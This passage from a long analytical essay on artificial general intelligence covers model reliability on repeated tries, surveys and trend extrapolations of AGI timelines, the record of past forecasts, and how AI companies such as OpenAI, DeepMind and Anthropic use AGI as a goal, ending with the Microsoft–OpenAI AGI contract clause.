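Arithmetic explains part of the gap between the columns. If a model is right with probability p on each try and its errors are independent, it gets all 16 answers right with probability p¹⁶, which is about 70% when p is 97.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra does much better than this because its errors are concentrated in a few questions, which it gets wrong almost every time.

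This arithmetic also helps explain why the same kind of system can prove deep theorems but miscount mugs. In mathematics, a single success is enough. If a model has a 5% chance of finding a proof and researchers run it 100 times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, and Lean can identify the proof that works. A customer service agent or a hospital needs nearly every attempt to be right, and often no software can identify the wrong ones.

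About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, most often about the positions or number of objects. With more thinking time, Gemini 4 Carbon's reliability rose by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but by only 3 on vision tasks. This gives some support to LeCun's view that text teaches a model too little about the physical world. In another 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle and ignored the detail that the testers had changed, a habit Chollet has complained about for years.

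The results don't prove that the models fall below human level. People answered the final questions correctly 90.8% of the time, so the best models were more accurate on a single try, even though Kelly and colleagues had selected questions that people found easy and models had failed. Nobody gave people the 16-try test, but if their errors were independent, they would get all 16 tries right only about 21% of the time. The errors probably aren't independent, but people also lose concentration, and the reviewers attributed nearly all of their mistakes to carelessness rather than to the questions.

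The test shows more clearly that models and people have different weaknesses. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models struggled with counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found among the easiest tasks. An employer can safely assume that a new hire who can prove theorems can also count mugs, but would need to test every such assumption about a model.

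By Chollet's criterion, AGI had not arrived in the summer of 2026, because Kelly and colleagues could still write hundreds of questions that were easy for people but that leading models got wrong. But they finished writing the questions in July, and by November the five best models were answering 96% to 98% of them correctly on the first try.

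## How the split affects forecasts

Published forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive range from a few years to several centuries from now. Some of this disagreement is about the technology itself, but a forecast also depends on who makes it, whether the question is about tasks or whole jobs, and which past trend the forecaster projects. The split between incremental and revolutionary approaches affects all of these.

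### Who makes the forecast

MIRI collected public predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, and AI Impacts, a project that studies such forecasts, sorted them by the predictor's field. For statements made since 2000, AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives a median date of 2033 among people working on AGI, 2051 among other AI researchers, 2031 among futurists and 2101 among everyone else. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* counts only 13 statements from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers and six from each of the remaining groups, so the medians for futurists and everyone else mean very little.

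In *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (2015), Katja Grace, who led the analysis, discusses three explanations for the 18-year gap. AGI researchers may be too optimistic about their own projects, as most people are. They may know more, because they work closer to the problem. Or people who already expect AGI soon may be more likely to go into AGI research.

Selection can produce a large gap in forecasts without any difference in knowledge. Suppose that, of 100 equally well-informed researchers, half expect human-level AI in 2035 and half in 2065. If 20 of the first 50 go into AGI research but only five of the second 50 do, the median is 2035 among AGI researchers and 2065 among the rest. Grace finds it hard to imagine that selection explains none of the real gap. The AGI researchers' dates deserve extra weight if those researchers know more, but not if selection explains most of the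 gap.

The spread of dates might help to decide between the explanations, but Grace found that the three expected patterns would look similar and roughly fit the data. Wishful thinking could shorten everyone's estimate by the same proportion, expertise might put AGI researchers' dates in a narrow band, and selection would leave the AGI group with mostly the early part of the wider field's range.

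People who publish predictions tend to give earlier dates, which skews such collections. Surveys reduce this problem. In 2012 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed several groups and received 170 responses. The median date for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2040 among people at two AGI conferences and 2050 among respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, a gap of ten years instead of 18. The median for the whole sample was also 2040, probably in part because the AGI groups supplied over 40% of the answers.

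In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three conferences in 2018, including one on human-level AI that incorporated that year's AGI conference. After adjusting for job, region and gender, they found that attendees of the human-level AI conference expected a single system able to do 99% of paid human tasks in roughly half the time that other respondents did. The range between the dates to which they assigned 10% and 90% probability was also about half as wide. Gruetzemacher and colleagues interpret the narrower range as less uncertainty, but halving the time until each date automatically halves the range. The result looks like the proportional shortening that Grace expected from wishful thinking, though selection could produce something similar.

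In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, polled fellows of the AAAI about superintelligence and reported a much more sceptical result. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years and 25% never. Etzioni thought this undermined Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence. But many of Müller and Bostrom's respondents could also have chosen "more than 25 years", which meant after 2041, because they typically expected human-level AI around 2040 and superintelligence within another 30 years.

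The AGI researchers' median forecast of 2033 looks more plausible now than it did in 2015. That is some evidence of expertise, but many of them were working on designs that contributed little to today's models, so they may have been roughly right about the date but wrong about the method.

### Tasks and occupations

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of this kind, collected answers in late 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It randomly assigned them to two groups. One group estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other estimated when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than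 human workers.

| Survey | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

If an occupation consists of tasks, a machine that does every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. Full automation should therefore be feasible no later than HLMI, but in all three surveys its forecast date was more than sixty years later. Respondents were randomly assigned one of the two questions, so the two groups probably had similar beliefs.

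Grace and colleagues don't know the reason for the gap but suggest several possible ones. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that no major disruption would hold up science. This difference would account for the gap only if researchers expected a catastrophe to set AI back by most of a century.

A better explanation is that respondents confused what machines could do with what employers would use them for. Both groups had instructions to think about feasibility, but "full automation of labor" sounds like a description of the economy. Even *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), describes this estimate as requiring economic deployment. If policy researchers can misread the definition, busy respondents probably did too.

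Earlier questions may also have influenced people's answers. Before the HLMI question, respondents considered a few specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, and researchers expected AI to be able to do most of the tasks on the list within ten years. Before the automation question, the other group considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The most common answers were computing and mathematical jobs. Someone who has just thought of a job that is very hard to automate will probably give a later date for the automation of all jobs.

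People may also think of a task as something small with a clear result. A surgeon's job includes deciding whether to operate, and many respondents might not have counted that as a task. On this reading, they doubted that being able to do separate tasks adds up to being able to do a job, which is close to Dreyfus and Mitchell's objection to the incremental approach.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked about this more directly. Their respondents' median forecast was 25 years for a collection of narrow systems that could together do 90% of paid tasks, and 32.5 years for one broad system that could do the same. At 99% of tasks, both medians were 50 years. So these respondents thought a broad system would take a little longer to reach 90%, but that the last few tasks were so hard that generality made no difference to the timing.

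The forecast date depends on how the question is asked, even when the definition stays the same. Half of the people in the 2023 survey gave a probability for each of several fixed years, and the other half gave a year for each of several fixed probabilities. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 34 years, and the second group's implied the same chance within 17. The headline date of 2047 combines the two with equal weight. The date of 2116 is even less reliable, because people in the fixed-years group were usually not asked about any year after 2073. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers, and the 2116 date comes partly from extending those curves.

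Respondents also seem to pay less attention to a survey's definitions than its writers do. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked researchers when machines would be able to do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid human (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). This is easier than doing every task better and more cheaply, but the forecast was 2060, almost the same as the 2016 forecast for the harder standard.

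The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of experts and of "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events, uses a stricter and clearer definition. To count as AGI, a commercial system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert in April and May 2026 gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the median forecast for when was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

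The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, which has a median probability of 80%. Multiplying that by the 50% chance of arrival by 2050 gives an overall chance of about 40%. Under the same assumption, the experts put a 75% chance on 2065 or earlier, so the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. Combining medians is a rough method, but reporting that experts expect AGI by 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century.

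### Hanson's extrapolation

Robin Hanson, an economist who worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993, wanted to make forecasts without asking researchers to imagine the future. From 2012 he asked specialists with about twenty years in a subfield what share of the distance to human-level ability it had covered in that time. He had them judge the subfield as people defined it twenty years earlier, because in hindsight it is easy to pick the areas that happened to do well.

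In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson puts the typical answer at 5 to 10%. If a subfield covers a fraction f of the distance in t years and continues at the same rate, the time remaining is

t/f − t.

With t = 20, an answer of 10% gives a total of 200 years, and 5% gives 400. Subtracting the 20 years that have already passed leaves 180 or 380 years. The table applies this calculation to some of the answers in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*.

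| Specialist and year | Subfield | Progress in 20 years | Human level at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 2392 |
| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | 2192 |
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | 2093 |
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | After 3990 |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | 2196 |

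Cardie and Kautz judged much the same subject three years apart, and the dates implied by their answers differ by about a century. When the percentages are this low, a small difference between them changes the implied date a great deal, and nobody can measure the distance to human-level language precisely enough to distinguish 5% from 7%.

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* calculates a median of 372 years from 2020 until human-level AI for Hanson's roughly 15 respondents, the same figure that Mitchell's answer gives. The same calculation for 107 machine learning researchers surveyed in 2016 gives 36 years. Hanson suggested that the difference came from experience, since he had asked only veterans. In the 2016 survey, the answers of the eight people with at least twenty years in their subfield do imply a longer wait, 142 years, compared with 24 years for those with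 less than ten years.

Newcomers might overestimate the progress they have seen. But veterans would also give lower average rates if progress had recently accelerated, because their twenty years include more of the slow period. In the 2016 survey, 67% said that progress in their subfield was accelerating. Some of the answers Hanson received also cast doubt on the assumption of a constant rate before he had finished collecting them. In 2016, Kautz and another respondent said progress had sped up in the previous five years, roughly when deep learning took over.

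The deeper problem is that the fraction of the distance covered is a bad measure of progress when growth is exponential. Suppose someone invests $1,000 at 10% a year and wants a million. After 48 years she has about $100,000, a tenth of her target. At her average dollar gain per year so far, the rest would take more than 430 years, but because her returns compound, it takes about 24.

Progress in AI has depended on inputs that grew exponentially. In the decades that Hanson's specialists were describing, computing power per dollar rose tenfold about every 7.7 years. If their subfields needed another 372 years of similar progress, they would need about 10⁴⁸ times as much computing power per dollar, which is physically impossible. Evolution produced human intelligence with vastly less. Hanson himself has suggested that better hardware lets researchers find better algorithms, which weakens the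 possible reply that AI lacks ideas rather than computation.

The forecasts for language were clearly wrong. In 2026 language models translate, summarise and answer questions at a level that, by Cardie's figures, they would have reached near the end of the century. Mitchell's early work used letter-string puzzles, such as what *ijk* becomes if *abc* becomes *abd*. By 2023 language models were good at ordinary puzzles of this kind.

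Some of Hanson's reasoning still holds. He was right that forecasters should ask about all the subfields, not only the successful ones, because a machine with broad human ability needs the slow ones too. Robots still struggle with housework, which supports Dollar's view. Hanson also said explicitly that his figures were for current rates of progress. If investment in computing stops growing, progress may slow, and a forecast based on the exceptional years since 2012 would then be too early.

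### Trends in computation and task length

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" forecast relied on trends in the inputs to AI rather than on opinions. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes how she projected the growth of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, then compared the result with guesses about how much computing power AGI would need, including one based on the computing capacity of a human brain. The forecast gave an even chance of transformative AI by around 2050.

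Cotra assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the computation needed for a given result every two or three years. Over six years, that would make algorithms four to eight times as efficient. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is a sixfold gain each year, which would make them more than 46,000 times as efficient over the same period. Their estimate is very uncertain, but an error in this one number can put a forecast out by decades even if its structure is right. Cotra's forecast also relies on a weighted average of guesses for the hardest question, how much computation AGI needs.

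METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses a more direct measure called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half of the time, where length is how long a human professional needs for the task. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that the horizon doubled about every seven months until mid-2024 and about every four months after that. By July 2026 the best models often completed tasks of 12 to 24 hours, and METR had run out of tasks long enough to measure these models properly.

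If the horizon was 16 hours in July 2026, it would take about seven doublings to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. It would reach that length in late 2028 at the faster rate and in the summer of 2030 at the slower one. This forecast differs from Hanson's estimate of centuries mostly because it extrapolates a different quantity. On an exponential scale, going from one hour to two is one of the eleven steps to 2,000 hours, although it is almost no progress on a linear scale.

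Wiblin gives several reasons not to treat a long time horizon as human-level ability. The tasks are well-specified software problems, which models do best because developers can check the results automatically and train on them. The human professionals had never seen the code before, and an employee who knew it might need only a tenth of the time. A model also fails half of its attempts at tasks as long as its time horizon. METR's rule of thumb is that the model always completes about a third of these tasks, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. Extra attempts help with the middle third, but an employer who wants to replace a whole team still needs someone for the tasks the model never completes.

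Wiblin also points out that coding agents became much more useful in late 2025 without any visible progress on continual learning or world models, which many people had considered necessary. This weakens forecasts that assume major progress requires a new design. The AAAI survey respondents who doubt that scaling alone will produce AGI may still be right, but AI may be able to do a great deal of economically valuable work without whatever is missing.

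### Gradual and sudden progress

Extrapolating a trend only works if the trend doesn't suddenly break. In 2021, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued at length about whether AI progress would break from its trend in this way. Christiano expected companies to build and profit from a slightly worse version of any powerful system before building the system itself. He had stated a precise version of this view in 2018, predicting that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

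Yudkowsky thought the decisive system might arrive before AI had changed the economy much. He argued that human brains are only a few times larger than those of chimpanzees and similar in structure, but only humans have built rockets. Christiano replied that evolution had not selected for the ability to build technology, whereas companies try hard to make their systems useful and so tend to find the large, easy gains early.

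Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding events on which their views gave different odds. They did differ on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more and Christiano at about 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in the summer of 2025. That result was about twice as likely on Yudkowsky's forecast as on Christiano's, so someone who had thought the two views equally likely should now give Yudkowsky's a probability of about two thirds. But both men thought the result unlikely, and a single contest can't settle their dispute about the world economy.

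AI ability can jump, gaining years of normal progress at once, or bend, starting to rise faster but without a sudden leap. Wiblin reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks, began to rise two to three times as fast when reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Christiano's view easily allows for this change, which was a bend.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, comes closer to a jump. The research group Epoch AI estimated in June that the model was about seven months ahead of trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. On the earlier trend, this ability would have appeared around November 2026. Yudkowsky had in mind a much larger jump, which would put a system years ahead of everything before it. How much a seven-month jump matters depends on how quickly people can respond.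 A company that needs a year to replace vulnerable software would have been late either way. One that planned to finish by October would have been ready if the model had arrived in November, but was exposed when it arrived in April.

Gradual progress doesn't imply a late date. Hanson, who also expects gradual progress, argues in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that AI is unlikely to be "lumpy" enough to arrive without much warning, and he puts it at least a century away. But Christiano now estimates a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. This estimate is hard to reconcile with his 2018 prediction, since world output will not have doubled over a four-year period by then.

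### The record of past forecasts

According to a common joke, human-level AI is always twenty years away. The joke's best-known support is a 2012 analysis by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who examined 95 dated predictions from the MIRI collection. More than a third put AI 15 to 25 years in the future, but nearly two thirds fell outside that range. The predictions span six decades and come only from people who chose to publish them, so there are only a few for most periods.

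The surveys don't show a constant horizon either.

| Survey | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012 | 2040 | 28 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 2060 | 41 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 2050, if it happens by 2100 | 24 |

In an even earlier poll, which Donald Michie published in 1973, most respondents expected to wait at least 50 years. From 2016 to 2022 the date stayed around 2060, so the wait shortened as the years passed, as expected if nothing surprising happens. Then the date moved 13 years earlier in one year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The definitions and samples differ, so the table is only a rough guide. When Zhang and colleagues resurveyed 49 people from the 2016 survey, the group's combined date had moved from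 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant.

Nobody can check a forecast for 2050 yet, but we can check some shorter ones. Predictions from the 1950s and 1960s were mostly far too early, while recent ones have more often been too late. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, researchers surveyed in 2022 thought AI would not write simple Python code until about 2027, but it could do so by 2023 or 2024.

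Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, scored forecasts of AI progress from the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic: developments they expected within six months took six to 18. Todd also included his own mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but they reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

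AI's progress in mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. The Navier–Stokes proof came 28 years earlier. Todd had estimated a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

LEAP's forecasts of task length also went out of date quickly. In April 2026, the longest software tasks that a model could complete 80% of the time took people about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos.

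Forecasters can also expect too much. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI automating its own research and becoming superintelligent in 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numbers with events and found that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both helped write the scenario, raised that estimate to about 75% in July. Todd thinks his forecast of $225 billion in annual revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

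Todd attributes many of his errors to one uncertainty, whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. It did, so forecasts of mathematics, coding and task length were all too low. These errors should therefore not count as separate evidence that experts are always too cautious. They also come mainly from subjects where software can check the answer, so they are a good reason to move forecasts about such subjects earlier, but a weaker reason to do the same for nursing or management.

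Insiders' early dates could reflect bias or knowledge. Company leaders have strong financial reasons to exaggerate, and optimists are surely more likely to become leaders, but over these 18 months their forecasts were more accurate than outsiders'. They had seen unreleased models, which probably helps more with a forecast for next year than with one for 2050.

Dwarkesh Patel had been one of the better-known people predicting a longer wait for AGI, because models cannot learn on the job. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says he has changed his mind. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He argues that results in AI research, like those in mathematics, are often easy to check,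 and that automated researchers would then make many years of progress in one.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still rejects the claim that current models could automate all white-collar work, but his new forecast doesn't require them to. If AI systems can do AI research, they can look for the missing abilities themselves, so needing a new design no longer implies a long wait. The weak point is the claim that AI research is checkable enough. Wiblin warns that coding is only one part of that research, and that the messier parts could lag by many years.

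Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, is more cautious. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. That is ten years later than Patel's date, but Patel is forecasting when AI will match human experts, and Erdil when it will automate all work, including physical work. Part of the difference comes from the long-standing distinction between tasks and occupations. Erdil also expects that by the end of 2027 AI will beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, so at least some of his forecast will be easy to check.

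## How AI companies use AGI as a goal

A forecaster can leave the meaning of AGI fairly loose, but a company that makes AGI its goal has to use that goal to choose between projects, attract staff and investors, and judge when the work is finished. AGI has worked well as a goal for raising money and hiring people, but it has been much less useful for choosing projects and has hardly helped anyone decide when the work is done.

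### Money, staff and projects

In a talk that IBTimes UK reported after Google bought DeepMind, Demis Hassabis said the company's founders wanted "a kind of Apollo Programme mission for AI". The mission was to "solve intelligence and use it to solve everything else", and over 100 research scientists had joined by then. In DeepMind's *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation* (2019), Hassabis recalls that AI was "a very unfashionable area" in 2010, so DeepMind had few rivals for researchers who wanted to work on general intelligence.

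OpenAI needed a great deal of money. According to its *Our structure*, it began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Fortune (2019) reported that OpenAI capped its first investors' profits at 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $10 million could make up to $1 billion. Such a high cap made sense to people who thought AGI might produce almost unlimited wealth, though it would be pointless at a company selling translation software. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019. In the joint announcement (Microsoft, 2019), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the creation of AGI "the most important technological development in human history".

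The goal also affected what OpenAI worked on, at least at first. The most obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, but OpenAI (2019) said that this "would mean changing our focus", so it planned to license some of its technology to Microsoft instead.

The goal of building AGI rules out very few projects. Hassabis's 2019 article describes the mission as "understanding and recreating intelligence itself", then lists work on a strategy game, hospital patients, wildlife in the Serengeti, wind farms and app recommendations for Google's Play Store. If general intelligence consists of many abilities, almost any of these projects can count as a contribution to it, and one that contributes nothing can still help fund those that do. A manager who has to choose between two projects therefore needs a more specific goal.

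In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. The promise is serious, since keeping it could end the company's own attempt. But to apply it, OpenAI's leaders would have to agree on which rivals are safety-conscious and how likely they are to succeed. Informed people currently disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, so the leaders could probably always find a reason to think the condition had not been met.

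In April 2026 Altman published a new set of principles for OpenAI, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) noted that they focus much less on AGI. The term "AGI" appears twelve times in the charter and twice in the principles. The principles also leave out the charter's promise to stop and assist. Altman expects only that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on safety problems before going further, and he warns that the principles may change.

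### What the companies are trying to build

OpenAI defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is close to Nilsson's employment test. Fifteen months later, in the announcement of Microsoft's investment, Greg Brockman described a far more capable system that would master more fields than any one person, each to the level of a world expert, and combine the skills of Curie, Turing and Bach. A system that could do the work of most accountants, programmers and warehouse staff but composed mediocre music might satisfy the charter's definition, but it would fall well short of Brockman's description.

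*AI will help us understand very fabric of reality* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2024) gives DeepMind's definition of AGI as a system that can perform almost any cognitive task at a human level. The definition leaves out economic value. A system with no robot body could meet this standard, but whether it could meet OpenAI's depends on how much economically valuable work is physical.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, avoids the term AGI. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* he called it imprecise and wrote instead about "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, work alone on tasks for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies. He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The definition is clearer than most, but the number of copies depends partly on the supply of chips, so the same model could count as powerful AI at a company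 with huge data centres but not at a smaller one.

Other companies have raised their goal from AGI to superintelligence, though they don't always mean a more general system. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg moved Meta's AI work into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone. Later that year Mustafa Suleyman, formerly of DeepMind and by then head of Microsoft's AI division, set up a team to build "humanist superintelligence". He wanted systems that solve particular problems and tend to keep to one domain, such as medical diagnosis. In Morris and colleagues' grid, a superhuman diagnostician is a narrow system like AlphaFold, so part of Microsoft's superintelligence programme is incremental research.

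Safe Superintelligence has used its goal most strictly to choose projects. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024 with one goal and one planned product, a safe superintelligence, so that nothing else would distract its staff. Investors put in billions of dollars before it had a product. The disadvantage is that the company has no customers to find faults in its systems. Sutskever seems to have recognized this, because he told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that he now saw more value in releasing AI gradually and that the plan might change.

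In China, too, companies with very different businesses have the same stated goal. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company was aiming for AGI and would concentrate on research rather than applications. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named AGI as the company's main AI objective in 2025. But Alibaba also rents out computing power, so it profits when customers run large models, whether or not those models bring AGI closer.

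### AlphaFold

DeepMind's best-known scientific result, AlphaFold, is a narrow system that predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of amino acids that make up its chain. Hassabis and Manyika write that after AlphaGo's victory in 2016, DeepMind's researchers felt ready to tackle important open problems in science, with protein folding at the top of the list.

In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis (2024) described a method for Go and many scientific problems, where a system has to find the best solution among an enormous number of combinations. Researchers first train a model of the problem, from data or simulation, and then use it to guide a search towards some objective. In biology, a chain of 100 amino acids that could each take only three positions would have 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Lighthill thought this kind of combinatorial explosion would defeat general programs.

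The description fits AlphaGo better than AlphaFold, though. The 2020 version of AlphaFold uses a network to produce the structure directly, instead of searching through shapes one by one. The network relies heavily on data from related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together as species evolve, they are probably in contact. Hassabis said in Semafor's *Demis Hassabis on what’s next after his Nobel Prize* that AlphaFold needed "its own bespoke architecture". DeepMind carried over mostly people, experience with neural networks and confidence that they would work from its Go project.

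The slogan of DeepMind's founders was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, but the company spent years on protein folding and solved it with AlphaFold before achieving general intelligence. One attraction was surely that protein folding, unlike AGI, had a regular contest with unseen test cases and a score. DeepMind won that contest in 2018, and Hassabis received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold.

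Whether AlphaFold was a detour depends on what the real goal was. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), James Manyika says that Hassabis's ultimate goal was always to use AI to solve problems in science, and calls AlphaFold his "first proof point". On that account, AGI is a means of solving scientific problems, and AlphaFold solved one without it. If the goal is AGI itself, AlphaFold contributed money, talent and reputation, but very little to the design of a general system.

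### The pull of products

OpenAI did not keep to its plan of avoiding products. In *Built for broad benefit*, two of its leaders, Altman and Pachocki (2026), divide its history into phases and date the second from when "we became a product company". They say a third is now beginning, in which "frontier capability is only part of the job" and the bigger task is to turn it into tools that people can use. One of their three current goals is to give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI". This sounds more like a subscription product, whereas in 2018 OpenAI treated AGI as an event for which the world had to prepare.

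Campaigners who opposed OpenAI's 2025 restructuring argued that the company had put shipping products ahead of safety, according to Fortune (2025). Altman answers that society has to get used to each level of AI in turn, and that OpenAI learns from how people use its systems. OpenAI also needs the revenue to pay for computing power.

It is difficult to say how much effort products have taken away from AGI. When OpenAI trains a model to fix more of its customers' software bugs, it also improves the general model that its own researchers use, but designing a checkout page doesn't improve that model. The charter makes product work harder to separate from work on AGI, because it measures AGI by economically valuable work. By that definition, every extra job that customers will pay a model to do is a small step towards AGI, so people inside a company would find it hard to tell whether it was approaching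 AGI or drifting into ordinary software sales.

DeepMind faced the same pressure from its owner, Google. Another Google AI laboratory, Google Brain, had worked on both research and Google's products from the start, according to Google DeepMind. Google merged the two laboratories under Hassabis in 2023. Brain had invented the transformer while working on translation, so the laboratory closer to Google's products contributed more to the design of today's general models than DeepMind, which had set out to build AGI.

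### The Microsoft–OpenAI clause

A vague definition of AGI does little harm in a mission statement, but it matters more in a contract. OpenAI and Microsoft put the term into a contract in 2019 and changed its meaning over the next seven years.

| Terms | Who recognises AGI | What changes at AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's licence covers only "pre-AGI" technology |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI's board, by a method Microsoft approves | Microsoft's exclusive rights end |
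| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and an expert panel verifies it | Exclusive rights, revenue payments and access to research methods end |
| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing |

Microsoft could sell what OpenAI made on the way to AGI, but not AGI itself. The original purpose of this restriction was to keep a technology that might change the world from ending up solely with one profit-driven company, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*. OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. VentureBeat's *OpenAI’s six-member board will decide ‘when we’ve attained AGI’* pointed out that this left the decision to six people, although experts were far from agreeing on a definition.

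These terms gave OpenAI an incentive to declare AGI early, because a declaration would remove its most valuable technology from Microsoft's licence. They gave Microsoft an incentive to insist that AGI was still a long way off. OpenAI's board had a primary duty to humanity rather than to investors, which may have limited the temptation to declare AGI early. In 2019, people apparently laughed at the clause.

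In 2023, Microsoft committed another $10 billion to OpenAI, much of it in cloud computing rather than cash (Fortune, 2024). The companies added a definition of "Sufficient AGI" to their agreement. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report by The Information, a technology news site, that to meet this definition, OpenAI's systems would have to be able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion in total.

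Reports differed on whether OpenAI would have to earn this money or only show that it could. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* said OpenAI had to generate the returns, and added that the company did not expect its first annual profit until 2029. On that reading, the contract's definition of AGI would not have been met until well into the 2030s, whatever the models could do. A later Decoder article said the systems needed only the capacity to earn the money. In that case OpenAI could meet the definition with a convincing financial forecast, though Microsoft had to approve the method behind it.

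The 2023 terms sensibly protected Microsoft's large investment, since OpenAI could no longer take the technology away before it was valuable enough to repay its backers. But earnings are a very poor measure of general intelligence. A company with a monopoly on one narrow product could earn $100 billion, and if several companies had equally general systems, they might undercut each other until none made much profit.

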